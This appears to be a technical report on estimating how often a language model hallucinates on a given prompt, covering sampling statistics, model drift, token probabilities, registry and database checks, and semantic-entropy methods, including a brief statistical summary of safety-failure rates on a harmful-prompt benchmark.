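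It's hard to choose n in advance because p is unknown. Broadwater suggests sampling until the estimate stabilizes and finds little further gain after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough for common failures, but it is risky for rare ones. If p = 0.01, 50 samples contain no hallucinations 61% of the time, and the estimate looks stable at zero. A better rule is to stop after a fixed number k of hallucinations, say 100, which gives a relative error of about 10% for any small p. The unbiased estimate is then (k − 1)/(n − 1). A cap on n keeps sampling from running too long if p is tiny.

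### When the samples are not independent

All of these formulas assume n independent draws with the same p. A cache can break this assumption by returning a stored answer instead of a new one, so a thousand requests might contain only ten real samples. (Many providers also cache the computation for the prompt, which is harmless here because the model still draws a new answer.) Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, checked for stored answers and found 100 unique samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. Looking for duplicate texts works well for long answers, but when the answer is a single number, most genuine samples are identical, and response times or request identifiers are better evidence.

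The provider may also change the model without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses that programs send requests to) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the prompt "x", requested one token and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared the averages in neighbouring windows of 24 readings and flagged unusually large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

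That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At this average rate, a month-long sampling run has about a 7% chance of spanning a change, compared with 0.2% for a day-long run. The rate varied between providers, from none on 19 OpenAI endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. A change in token probabilities may not change p for the prompt of interest.

Live retrieval changes p more directly, because when the model searches the web before answering, new pages or a different ranking can change what it reads. Supplying the same saved documents every time keeps p constant, but the result applies only to those documents. To estimate the rate that users of the live system face, one has to run a new search for each sample and keep sampling long enough to see how the search results vary.

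Finally, the state of the server can affect the answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

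The cause is that a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks higher. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test that software took at least 60% longer.

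Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but a near-tie between a true and a false token could flip in the same way. On an ordinary server, p can therefore lie between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the randomness from sampling is usually much larger than this effect.

### Comparing batches

Drawing all the samples within an hour reduces the risk of a model update but ties the estimate to the conditions in that hour. A sensible compromise is to draw several short batches at different times and compare them. Suppose there are B batches of m samples each, with k₁, k₂, …, k_B hallucinations. The dispersion ratio is

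φ = Σ (k_b − m·p̂)² / [(B − 1) · m · p̂(1 − p̂)]

where p̂ is the rate over all batches. If p is constant and the samples are independent, φ should be close to 1. A value well above 1 indicates overdispersion.

For example, suppose ten daily batches of 300 samples contain 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 9, 8, 11, 7 and 11 hallucinations. The total is 60 in 3,000, so p̂ = 2%. The squared deviations from the average of 6 add up to 118, and the binomial variance per batch is 5.88, so φ = 118/(9 × 5.88) ≈ 2.2. If p were constant, a ratio this high would occur about 2% of the time. When batches contain very few hallucinations, shuffling the labels between batches many times and recalculating φ each time is a safer way to compute this probability.

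If the cause is unknown, one can multiply the standard error by √φ, which here raises it from 0.26 to 0.38 percentage points. But the rate rose from 0.9% in the first five batches to 3.1% in the last five, so the model may have changed in between. Because the 2% average describes neither period, two separate estimates would be more useful.

A ratio near 1 does not rule out problems. Small batches with few hallucinations can hide a large change in p. A cache that persists across batches can make their results too similar, pushing φ below 1. The comparison also can't detect a change that happened before the first batch.

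### Reading the rate from token probabilities

Sampling is sometimes unnecessary for short answers. A 2016 survey measured Mount Bartle Frere, in Queensland, Australia, at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give an older figure of 1,622 metres. If we take the survey as correct, an answer of 1,622 metres is a hallucination.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". It writes the height as three tokens: "1", a comma and the last three digits. After the comma, the probability was 99.3% for "611", 0.7% for "622" and about 0.001% for everything else. In 500 runs of the same prompt at temperature 1, 494 answers gave 1,611 and 6 gave 1,622. The sampled rate of 1,622 is 1.2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 2.6%, which includes the 0.7% token probability. Estimating a rate of 0.7% to within 10% of its value by sampling would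 take about 14,000 runs.

Strictly, the first two tokens count as well:

P("1,622") = P("1") · P("," after "1") · P("622" after "1,")

Here the first two factors are close to 1 and only one false answer matters, so p is approximately equal to the last factor. A model might also write "1622" without a comma or begin with a full sentence, and each of these alternatives adds its own product to p.

The same probabilities give an estimate for other temperatures. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, so the odds of "622" against "611" fall from about 1 in 140 to about 1 in 20,000. This covers only the choice between those two tokens, so experiments are needed to find out how temperature affects fabrication more generally.

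The exact prompt also matters. In this example, putting the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the question raised the probability of "622" from 0.7% to 67.9%.

The method has practical limits. When Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach returned token probabilities, and never for more than the 20 most likely tokens. The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, so averaging several readings is better. For a long answer, there are far too many possible texts to sum over.

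In reasoning models, the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding reasoning, but one can still sample many reasoning traces, read the probability of a false answer after each and average the results. This is usually more precise than labelling one final answer per trace because it removes the randomness of the last step. The gain is small if each trace already determines the answer.

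### A few samples of many prompts

Most evaluations take only a few samples of each prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater measured what this misses, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of harmful requests. They drew 5 answers per prompt from each of two small open-weight models, then 150 new answers per prompt in a separate run. A judge model labelled safety failures, such as harmful answers or inadequate refusals, rather than hallucinations, but the sampling problem is the same.

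| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

The average hardly moved because even 5 samples per prompt add up to 28,470 answers. But the number of prompts seen to fail depends on the number of samples per prompt, n, because a prompt with failure rate p fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01, that is 5% with 5 samples and 78% with 150. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen never failed in the first run, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the second. More sampling would probably raise the count again.

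Someone with many prompts and a limited budget can choose which prompts to sample more. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first run to predict a prompt's risk from its text, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen. Most of the hidden failures were still outside the top tenth, so a low predicted risk can't replace sampling the prompt itself.

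Labelling errors matter more as n grows. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe answers, evenly across prompts, 14% of prompts with no real failures would appear to fail at least once in 150 samples. The false-alarm rate for Gemma's answers must be below 0.1%, because only 3.8% of its prompts with no failure in the first run had one in the second. For Qwen the figure was 16%, so false alarms could account for a substantial share of the prompts that failed only in the second run.

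## Labelling by machine where the truth can be looked up

Choosing prompts whose answers an ordinary program can look up is the most reliable way to avoid a judge model's false alarms without paying people to label the answers. Such a program costs almost nothing to run and always gives identical answers the same label.

Machine labelling only works if someone knows the truth before the model answers. Researchers arrange that by generating documents from a database, by asking about things that don't exist, or by asking for names that a public registry would have to contain if they were real.

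### Documents built from a database

Most tests of document reading start with real documents and pay people to extract the facts. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, reverses the order with a method called RIKER. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor of AI software for businesses, and the documents are the kind a business would have: leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The method has five steps:

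1. A program fills several pools with invented people, companies and addresses.
2. It draws from the pools to create facts, such as who rents from whom, at what price, and whether the lease has a pet clause. It stores them in a database.
3. Templates turn the records into documents, with random variation in tone, standard wording and the order of sections. No language model writes any of the text.
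4. The program generates questions from the same database. Some need one document ("What is the monthly rent?"), while others need many ("How many leases does this landlord have?").
5. It compares the model's answers with the stored ones, allowing for different number formats and for lists in a different order.

All the documents draw on the same pools, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation. A new random seed produces a new set of documents, so a model can't have memorized the answers during training.

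RIKER also includes questions that have no answer. For some, the program picks a name from the unused part of a pool of names, so that it looks like the other names but appears in no document. The only correct response is "Unknown" or an equivalent. Others are about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that receive an invented answer.

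That is narrower than the hallucination rate, because a model that misreads the rent in a real lease is also hallucinating. Roig is right to score those errors separately. In a second study, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly at their best settings, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the probes and GLM to only 3.4%. A test with only answerable questions would not have revealed this difference.

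In the second study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on up to 200,000 tokens of documents. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate with 32,000 tokens, at 1.19%. The median model fabricated about a quarter of the time.

| Lowest fabrication rate at any setting | 32K | 128K | 200K |
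| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

These are best-case figures, because Roig chose the temperature and hardware that gave the least fabrication for each model and length. They will also tend to be a little too low, since each is the lowest of several noisy measurements.

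Fabrication rose between 32K and 128K for 19 of the 26 models that ran at both lengths. The lowest rate of any model rose from 1.19% at 32K to 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K. The last increase exaggerates the effect of length, because only 11 models ran at 200K and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32K. The effect also varies a lot between models. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had about the same rate at 32K but ended almost 60 percentage points apart.

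The effect of temperature was mixed. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42, and one of the three higher temperatures did so in 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. These counts hardly support that conclusion, because they compare zero with three higher temperatures combined. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, but it had the lowest rate in 47%.

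A temperature of 0 did have a clear drawback with long documents, because some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at 128K, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. Anyone measuring p this way should decide in advance how to count an answer that never finishes.

All of these rates are averages over questions, so they don't give p for any single question. Nearly all the 32K percentages are multiples of 1/1,008, which would fit 126 probes asked eight times each. GLM 4.5's 1.19% would then be 12 fabrications, which could come from 12 probes that each failed once, or from one probe that failed all eight times and another that failed four times. If every probe had a rate of 1.19%, usually none would fail more than once, so counting the failures per probe in the raw outputs would easily distinguish the two cases.

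Using few questions is also a problem. In Roig's first study, GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing at 32K, but that test had only about 11 probes, or 88 answers. At a fabrication rate of 1.19%, 88 independent answers would contain no fabrications 35% of the time.

### Requests for things that do not exist

A tester doesn't need documents if the request itself contains the falsehood. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 impossible programming requests. Some mention a package that no one has published, and others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Each request comes with a one-sentence explanation of why it is impossible. The benchmark also has 91 similar requests that are possible, to catch models that refuse everything. Only one of the 1,547 answers to those was a wrongful refusal.

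The impossible requests differed widely in difficulty. All 17 models hallucinated on 11 of them, at least 16 models did on 33, and none did on 10. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 23% to 90%. If each model were equally likely to hallucinate on every request, and the models erred independently, the expected number of requests on which all 17 hallucinated would be about 0.002.

Almost all models fail on some prompts, and almost none fail on others. But each model answered each prompt only once, so this spread is across prompts and models. If half the models failed on a prompt, it could be that half of them always fail on it or that all of them fail half the time. Nearly all the models ran at a temperature of 0, where even repeated sampling would give a failure rate close to 0 or 1 for each model on each prompt.

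Part of the spread may come from wording. Requests phrased as examples for internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for those phrased as questions from a learner. Each request had only one phrasing, so the comparison is between different requests, but adjusting for the type of request did not change how the phrasings ranked.

Knowing that a package doesn't exist is not always enough to label the answer. An answer might contain a warning that the package can't be found, followed by code that uses it anyway, or it might solve a different problem without acknowledging the change. Dasu and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 read each answer alongside the note and assign a label. Its labels matched a human's on 94% of 138 answers. They counted a warning followed by invented code as a hallucination. If such answers count as refusals instead, as other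 hedged errors do in this report, the overall hallucination rate falls from 54% to about 44%.

RIKER avoids needing a judge by telling the model what format to answer in. This makes the label more reliable, but it also changes the prompt, so the resulting p applies to the prompt with the formatting instruction.

### Names checked against a registry

Programmers download packages, which are reusable pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model invents a name, an attacker can register a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Because of this risk, package names are one of the most thoroughly tested kinds of hallucination. They are also easy to check because, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PackMonitor*, a registry is a finite list and any name is either on it or not, whereas most open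 questions have no such list of true answers.

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, define the package hallucination rate as the share of responses that contain at least one nonexistent package. In their example, 43 of 100 responses to the same request contain an invented package, so the rate is 43%. This is p, restricted to one kind of falsehood. But they considered a rate from a single prompt too fragile, so they averaged over many tasks and phrasings, with five repeats of each request. Rates for the 11 models ranged from 0.22% for one model on JavaScript to 46% for another on Python.

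In the best-known early study, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Aleksandr Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Their rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least in this small group.

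Those percentages are shares of package mentions. As a share of answers, the rates ran from 2.15% to 3.39%, and GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate instead of the highest because it refused so many requests. The share of answers is the right quantity for p. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) instead computes the share of false names for each prompt and averages over prompts. If the answer to one prompt names a single package, which is false, and the answer to another names nine real ones, the share of false mentions is 10%, but the average share per prompt is 50%.

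Churilov's program finds package names by searching for installation commands, such as "pip install" followed by a name, and by parsing the code for import statements, which load a package into a program. It then looks up each name in the live registry by two separate methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It labels a name absent only if all four checks agree, and labels unclear results "unknown".

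Earlier versions of the paper used old package lists and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks removed 296 (21%) of the 1,394 mentions originally counted as hallucinations. The largest group, 189 mentions, came from correct code, because a Python package can be imported under a different name. PyYAML, for instance, is imported as "yaml". Another 51 mentions were of packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists.

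### Repeating the same prompt

Many invented names recur. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names but 42% of all false mentions. However, each model answered each prompt only once, so these are repeats across different prompts.

Learning about the distribution for one prompt requires sending that prompt repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues also studied repetition and found, according to *Refusing the Impossible*, that invented names are "often repeated". Liu and colleagues write that models often repeat a small set of false names, which makes the attack practical. This is evidence against the idea that each false name is a one-off error, though its strength depends on how the researchers chose the prompts.

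Suppose that they take every prompt that produced a hallucination in one sample and send it once more. Let R be the share that hallucinate again. The probability that a prompt with rate p hallucinates twice is p², so

R = (average of p²) / (average of p)

If every prompt has a rate of 3%, R is 3%. If 3% of prompts always hallucinate and the rest never do, the average is still 3% but R is 100%. R therefore contains information that the average lacks, and it gives the variance of p across prompts:

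variance of p = average of p × (R − average of p)

With an average p of 3% and R = 50%, the standard deviation of p is about 12 percentage points. R is higher than a typical prompt's rate because prompts with high rates are more likely to fail the first time and so enter the second round. Estimating the whole distribution of p requires many samples of each prompt, including prompts that passed the first time.

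Counting how often the same name comes back can underestimate R. If a prompt always produces one of ten false names with equal probability, two samples will match only 10% of the time, but both will always be hallucinated. A registry check labels each answer separately, so it counts these errors whether or not they match.

Krishna and colleagues ran each prompt five times and Roig ran each eight times, which is the right design for this question. But both report averages over prompts, which don't show how hallucinations are distributed across repeats of a single prompt.

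### Where a lookup gives the wrong label

A lookup can make the same mistake every time, and more samples won't correct it. If the right answer to a prompt uses the import name "yaml" and the lookup doesn't recognize it, a model that always answers correctly will appear to have a hallucination rate of 100%. Errors of this kind raised Churilov's average rates over thousands of prompts by roughly a quarter. In a plot of p across prompts, they would create a false cluster near 1, where one would look for self-consistent errors. It is therefore worth reading a few of the flagged answers when measuring p for one prompt, which takes minutes because most will contain the same few names.

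Parsing can also miss hallucinations. Churilov's program reads only the first package after "pip install" and ignores requirements files and several other installation methods. A prompt whose answers usually use one of those methods would seem safer than it is.

About 1% of the false names (25 of 2,282) became the names of real packages within about six months. Checking old answers against today's registry would count those hallucinations as correct, so Churilov compares the date of each package with the date of the answer. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an invented name is more likely to match a real package by chance in a larger registry. When they counted, npm (JavaScript) had 3.4 million packages, PyPI (Python) had 605,000 and crates.io (Rust) had 170,000. If they are right, the same tendency to guess would give a lower measured rate in JavaScript than in Rust.

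A model can recommend a real package that is wrong for the task. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. That package exists but does something unrelated. While a model is writing an installation command, Liu and colleagues' system, PackMonitor, blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the approved list. This reduced the rate of invented packages to zero for all five models they tested, but a registry check still can't show whether the models chose suitable packages.

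Many false claims involve no invented name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 43% of the hallucinations were false comments or explanations about code that could run and used only real components. Even when the request mentioned something nonexistent, 18% of the hallucinations were of this kind, because the model wrote ordinary code and attached the fictional name to it.

The hardest problem is knowing whether a rate measured on checkable prompts applies to other prompts. Roig claims only that a system that can't extract known facts from RIKER's artificial documents will fail on real ones, and that success there doesn't guarantee success on real documents. That is sensible, though even the first part is an assumption that neither study tests.

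Transfer is likely to be poor for several reasons. Krishna and colleagues found that requests for a package they knew to be fictional led to hallucinations nearly twice as often as ordinary coding requests, although they made far fewer requests for the fictional package. In Churilov's data, about 5% of mentions were false names when a language model wrote the questions, compared with 2% to 3% when the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Both sets are about code, and the program checked both in the same way.

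Progress on one kind of falsehood may not carry over to another either. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, while the rate on nonexistent packages and features fell only from 88% to 61%. If two kinds of impossible programming request differ this much, a fabrication rate for leases is weak evidence of how often a model fabricates answers to a question on medieval history.

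Checkable prompts can still help with open ones, for example by providing answers with known labels for measuring a judge's errors. Sometimes part of an open answer is checkable too. If a prompt asks for a summary of research with references, a program can look up each reference in a library catalogue. If the catalogue is complete and the program reads the references correctly, the share of samples with at least one invented reference estimates a lower bound on p. The summary may also contain other false claims, which the catalogue can't detect.

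## Labelling by agreement between samples

Most prompts have no registry or database to check the answers against, but comparing samples gives some information about which answers are false. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well. When it invents a detail, many candidates are about equally likely, so the detail tends to change between samples. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so we can tell without knowing the real date that at least two are wrong.

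Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use token probabilities to explain the pattern. Messi appears so often in the training data that "footballer" is far more likely than "carpenter" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are spread over many professions, so repeated samples will give different ones.

### Checking one answer against the others

SelfCheckGPT turns this idea into a score for each sentence of an answer. The version that uses a language model for the comparisons works as follows:

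1. Generate the answer to be checked at temperature 0.
2. Draw 20 more samples of the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence and each sample, ask a model whether the sample supports the sentence. "No" scores 1, "Yes" scores 0 and anything else scores 0.5.
4. Average the scores over the 20 samples.

A sentence that 14 of the 20 samples support gets a score of 0.3. A true detail that few samples mention gets a high score, because a sample that omits it doesn't support it. Another version of SelfCheckGPT reduces this problem by ignoring neutral samples and weighing only contradiction against support.

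Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. It detected false sentences better than methods based on GPT-3's own token probabilities did. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method works on models that rarely make mistakes.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with the rest. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), instead measures how widely the whole set of samples is spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used these steps:

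1. **Sample.** Draw ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. **Test pairs for mutual entailment.** One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second, then tested the other direction.
3. **Form meaning clusters.** Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it starts a new one.
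4. **Compute the entropy.** With q_c for the share of samples in cluster c,

H = −Σ q_c · ln q_c

The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if they all differ in meaning. If token probabilities are available, one can add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster instead of counting them. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting, which needs only the text, works about as well.

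The entailment test has to include the question. "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but on its own it isn't a statement and so entails nothing.

Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that don't conflict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program formed two clusters and flagged the answer as a likely error, although the reference answer was 1998.

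Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, because it treats every paraphrase as a different answer.

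More recent results are mostly a little lower. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) obtained 0.66 to 0.78 with three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. With one of the models, they also report scores of 0.55 to 0.69 for two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

Performance also depends on the type of question. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) reports AUROCs for three similar models of 0.78 to 0.90 on arithmetic word problems, but only 0.48 to 0.77 on factual questions. A likely reason is that calculations can go wrong in many ways, while a common misconception produces the same wrong answer every time.

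*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that semantic entropy, which should be higher for wrong answers, was higher for correct ones in very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). This evidence is weak because the test had only 600 answers and drew five samples for each question.

An AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers to different questions, so none of these figures is a hallucination rate. A score could rank every wrong answer above every correct one whether 5% or 50% of the answers were wrong. In most of these tests, only one answer per question was judged, and it was generated at low temperature.

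### From clusters to a rate

The clusters are more useful for estimating p than the entropy is. Suppose that ten answers to one prompt fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If the question has only one correct answer, at most one cluster can be true. That leaves four possibilities:

| True cluster | Hallucinated answers | Hallucination rate in the sample |
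| --- | --- | --- |
| The cluster of 6 | 4 | 40% |
| The cluster of 3 | 7 | 70% |
| The cluster of 1 | 9 | 90% |
| None | 10 | 100% |

The entropy is 0.90 nats in every row, so agreement alone can't determine which row is correct. Checking one answer from each cluster can. Let h_c be 1 if the checked answer is false and 0 if it is true. The estimate is then

p̂ = Σ q_c · h_c

Three checks are enough to label ten answers. The saving grows with the number of samples because most new answers fall into existing clusters. The 500 answers about the height of Mount Bartle Frere contained only two different heights, so two checks would label all of them.

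Clustering reduces the cost of labelling but doesn't make an estimate from ten samples more precise. If the answer in the cluster of 6 is true, p̂ is 40%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%. The money saved on checking is best spent on more samples.

Putting different answers in the same cluster can make many labels wrong. If the program groups "1,611 metres" with "1,622 metres", the result of a single check will apply to both. Reading a few randomly chosen members of each large cluster is a quick way to guard against this. Splitting a cluster by mistake does less harm, since it only adds a check.

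Refusals need their own cluster because they don't count as hallucinations. If the cluster of 3 in the example consisted of refusals, the possible hallucination rates would be 10%, 60% and 70%.

Even with no checks at all, the clusters put a lower bound on p. When only one meaning can be true, every answer outside the true cluster is either false or a refusal, and the true cluster can't be larger than the largest one. Therefore

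p ≥ 1 − (share of refusals) − (share of the largest cluster of answers)

In the original example the bound is 40%. With few samples, the largest cluster tends to look bigger than it is, so the estimated bound is too low on average. Averaging it over many prompts therefore still gives a lower bound on the average hallucination rate, without any labels. Splitting clusters by mistake does matter here, because it makes the bound too high, as it would for the two versions of the BSkyB date. The bound also fails for questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a river in France".

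Long answers don't cluster well. Ten biographies of the same person will nearly always differ in at least one claim, so they form ten clusters and need ten checks. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into separate claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim could answer. They drew three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the new answers respond to new prompts, so their spread doesn't show how often the original prompt would produce the same false claim.

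### False answers that never vary

If a model gives the same answer ten times, there is one cluster, the entropy is zero and the lower bound on p is 0%, whether the answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for false answers that a model gives consistently, which it may have learned from mistakes in its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They generated one answer to each question by greedy decoding and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing. They counted every other wrong greedy answer as inconsistent, even if 14 of the 15 samples agreed with it.

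They counted both kinds of error on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from prompts where p is close to 1, and comparing samples will expose fewer of them.

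Fifteen matching samples don't prove that p is exactly 1. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it could be as low as 0.82. The frequency of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. If a false token has a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1 and the true token is the only alternative, the false token would appear in all 15 samples 3.5% of the time at that temperature, but 40% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

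Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models, using separate test sets for the two kinds of error. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 are what one would expect. If every error has zero entropy and a share v of the correct answers has more than zero, the errors can only tie or lose, so

AUROC = (1 − v)/2

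The lowest score, 0.36, would correspond to v ≈ 27%. Semantic entropy does worse than guessing here because these errors stay the same across samples, while some correct answers vary.

Liew and colleagues found a milder failure. They drew five samples per question and kept only the questions on which the samples largely agreed. On those, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71. Five samples are a weaker filter than 15, which probably explains part of the difference. A false answer with a 70% chance of appearing in each sample appears in all five samples 17% of the time, but in all 15 only 0.5% of the time.

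In 2026, Li and colleagues reported how common the problem is for one model. They drew ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share with identical meaning is probably higher, because this figure counts only identical text. The 12% is a share of the questions the model got wrong, so it doesn't mean that 12% of all questions have a p near 1.

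Li and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models to vary their answers more. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.73 to as much as 0.84. The method may help a company that trains its own model, but it can't measure the original model's p, because training changes the distribution of answers.

Other methods use information that the samples don't contain. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of the model that gave the answer, and it scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer raised its scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. Liew and colleagues added noise to the model's internal representation of the question and measured the effect on the gradients, which show how a change in the model's weights would affect its answer. This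 method scored 0.70 to 0.78 on their questions. The classifier needs labelled examples to train on, and both methods need access to a model's internals.

A simpler way to use a second model is to compare its answers with the first model's. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If two models each give one answer every time and the answers conflict, at least one of them has a p near 1 on that prompt. A person, or a judge that can consult outside evidence, would have to check which one.

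Checking one answer per cluster catches false answers even when the samples agree on them. Ten identical false answers form one cluster, so a single check shows that all ten are wrong. The check is therefore still necessary when the samples agree.

### Estimating a rate from imagined examples

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT flag suspect answers. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead tries to estimate how often hallucinations occur, without using labels. Its method applies to in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples of a task followed by a new question.

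One of their prompts has four news snippets labelled "Sports", "Science", "World" and "Business", then a fifth, about British canoeists, without a label. Llama-2-7B answered it 24 times. Eighteen answers were "Sports" and six were something else, so the measured rate is 25%. This estimates p for a single prompt, but with 24 samples the 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 45%.

Three of the six wrong answers were "Olympics" and one was "Athletics". "Olympics" could reasonably describe a story on canoeists, and it is wrong only because the task requires a different label. Jesson and colleagues define hallucinations by this mismatch with the task. They assume that an unknown rule, f, generates the answers to questions of this kind. For a small number ε, they collect the answers that f is likely to give into a set with a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Any answer outside that set is a hallucination.

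Nobody knows f, but the examples in the prompt rule out many candidates. The posterior hallucination rate averages over the ones that remain. With D for the examples, x for the question and A(f, x) for the set of likely answers,

PHR(x) = ∫ P(answer is not in A(f, x) | x, D) dP(f | D)

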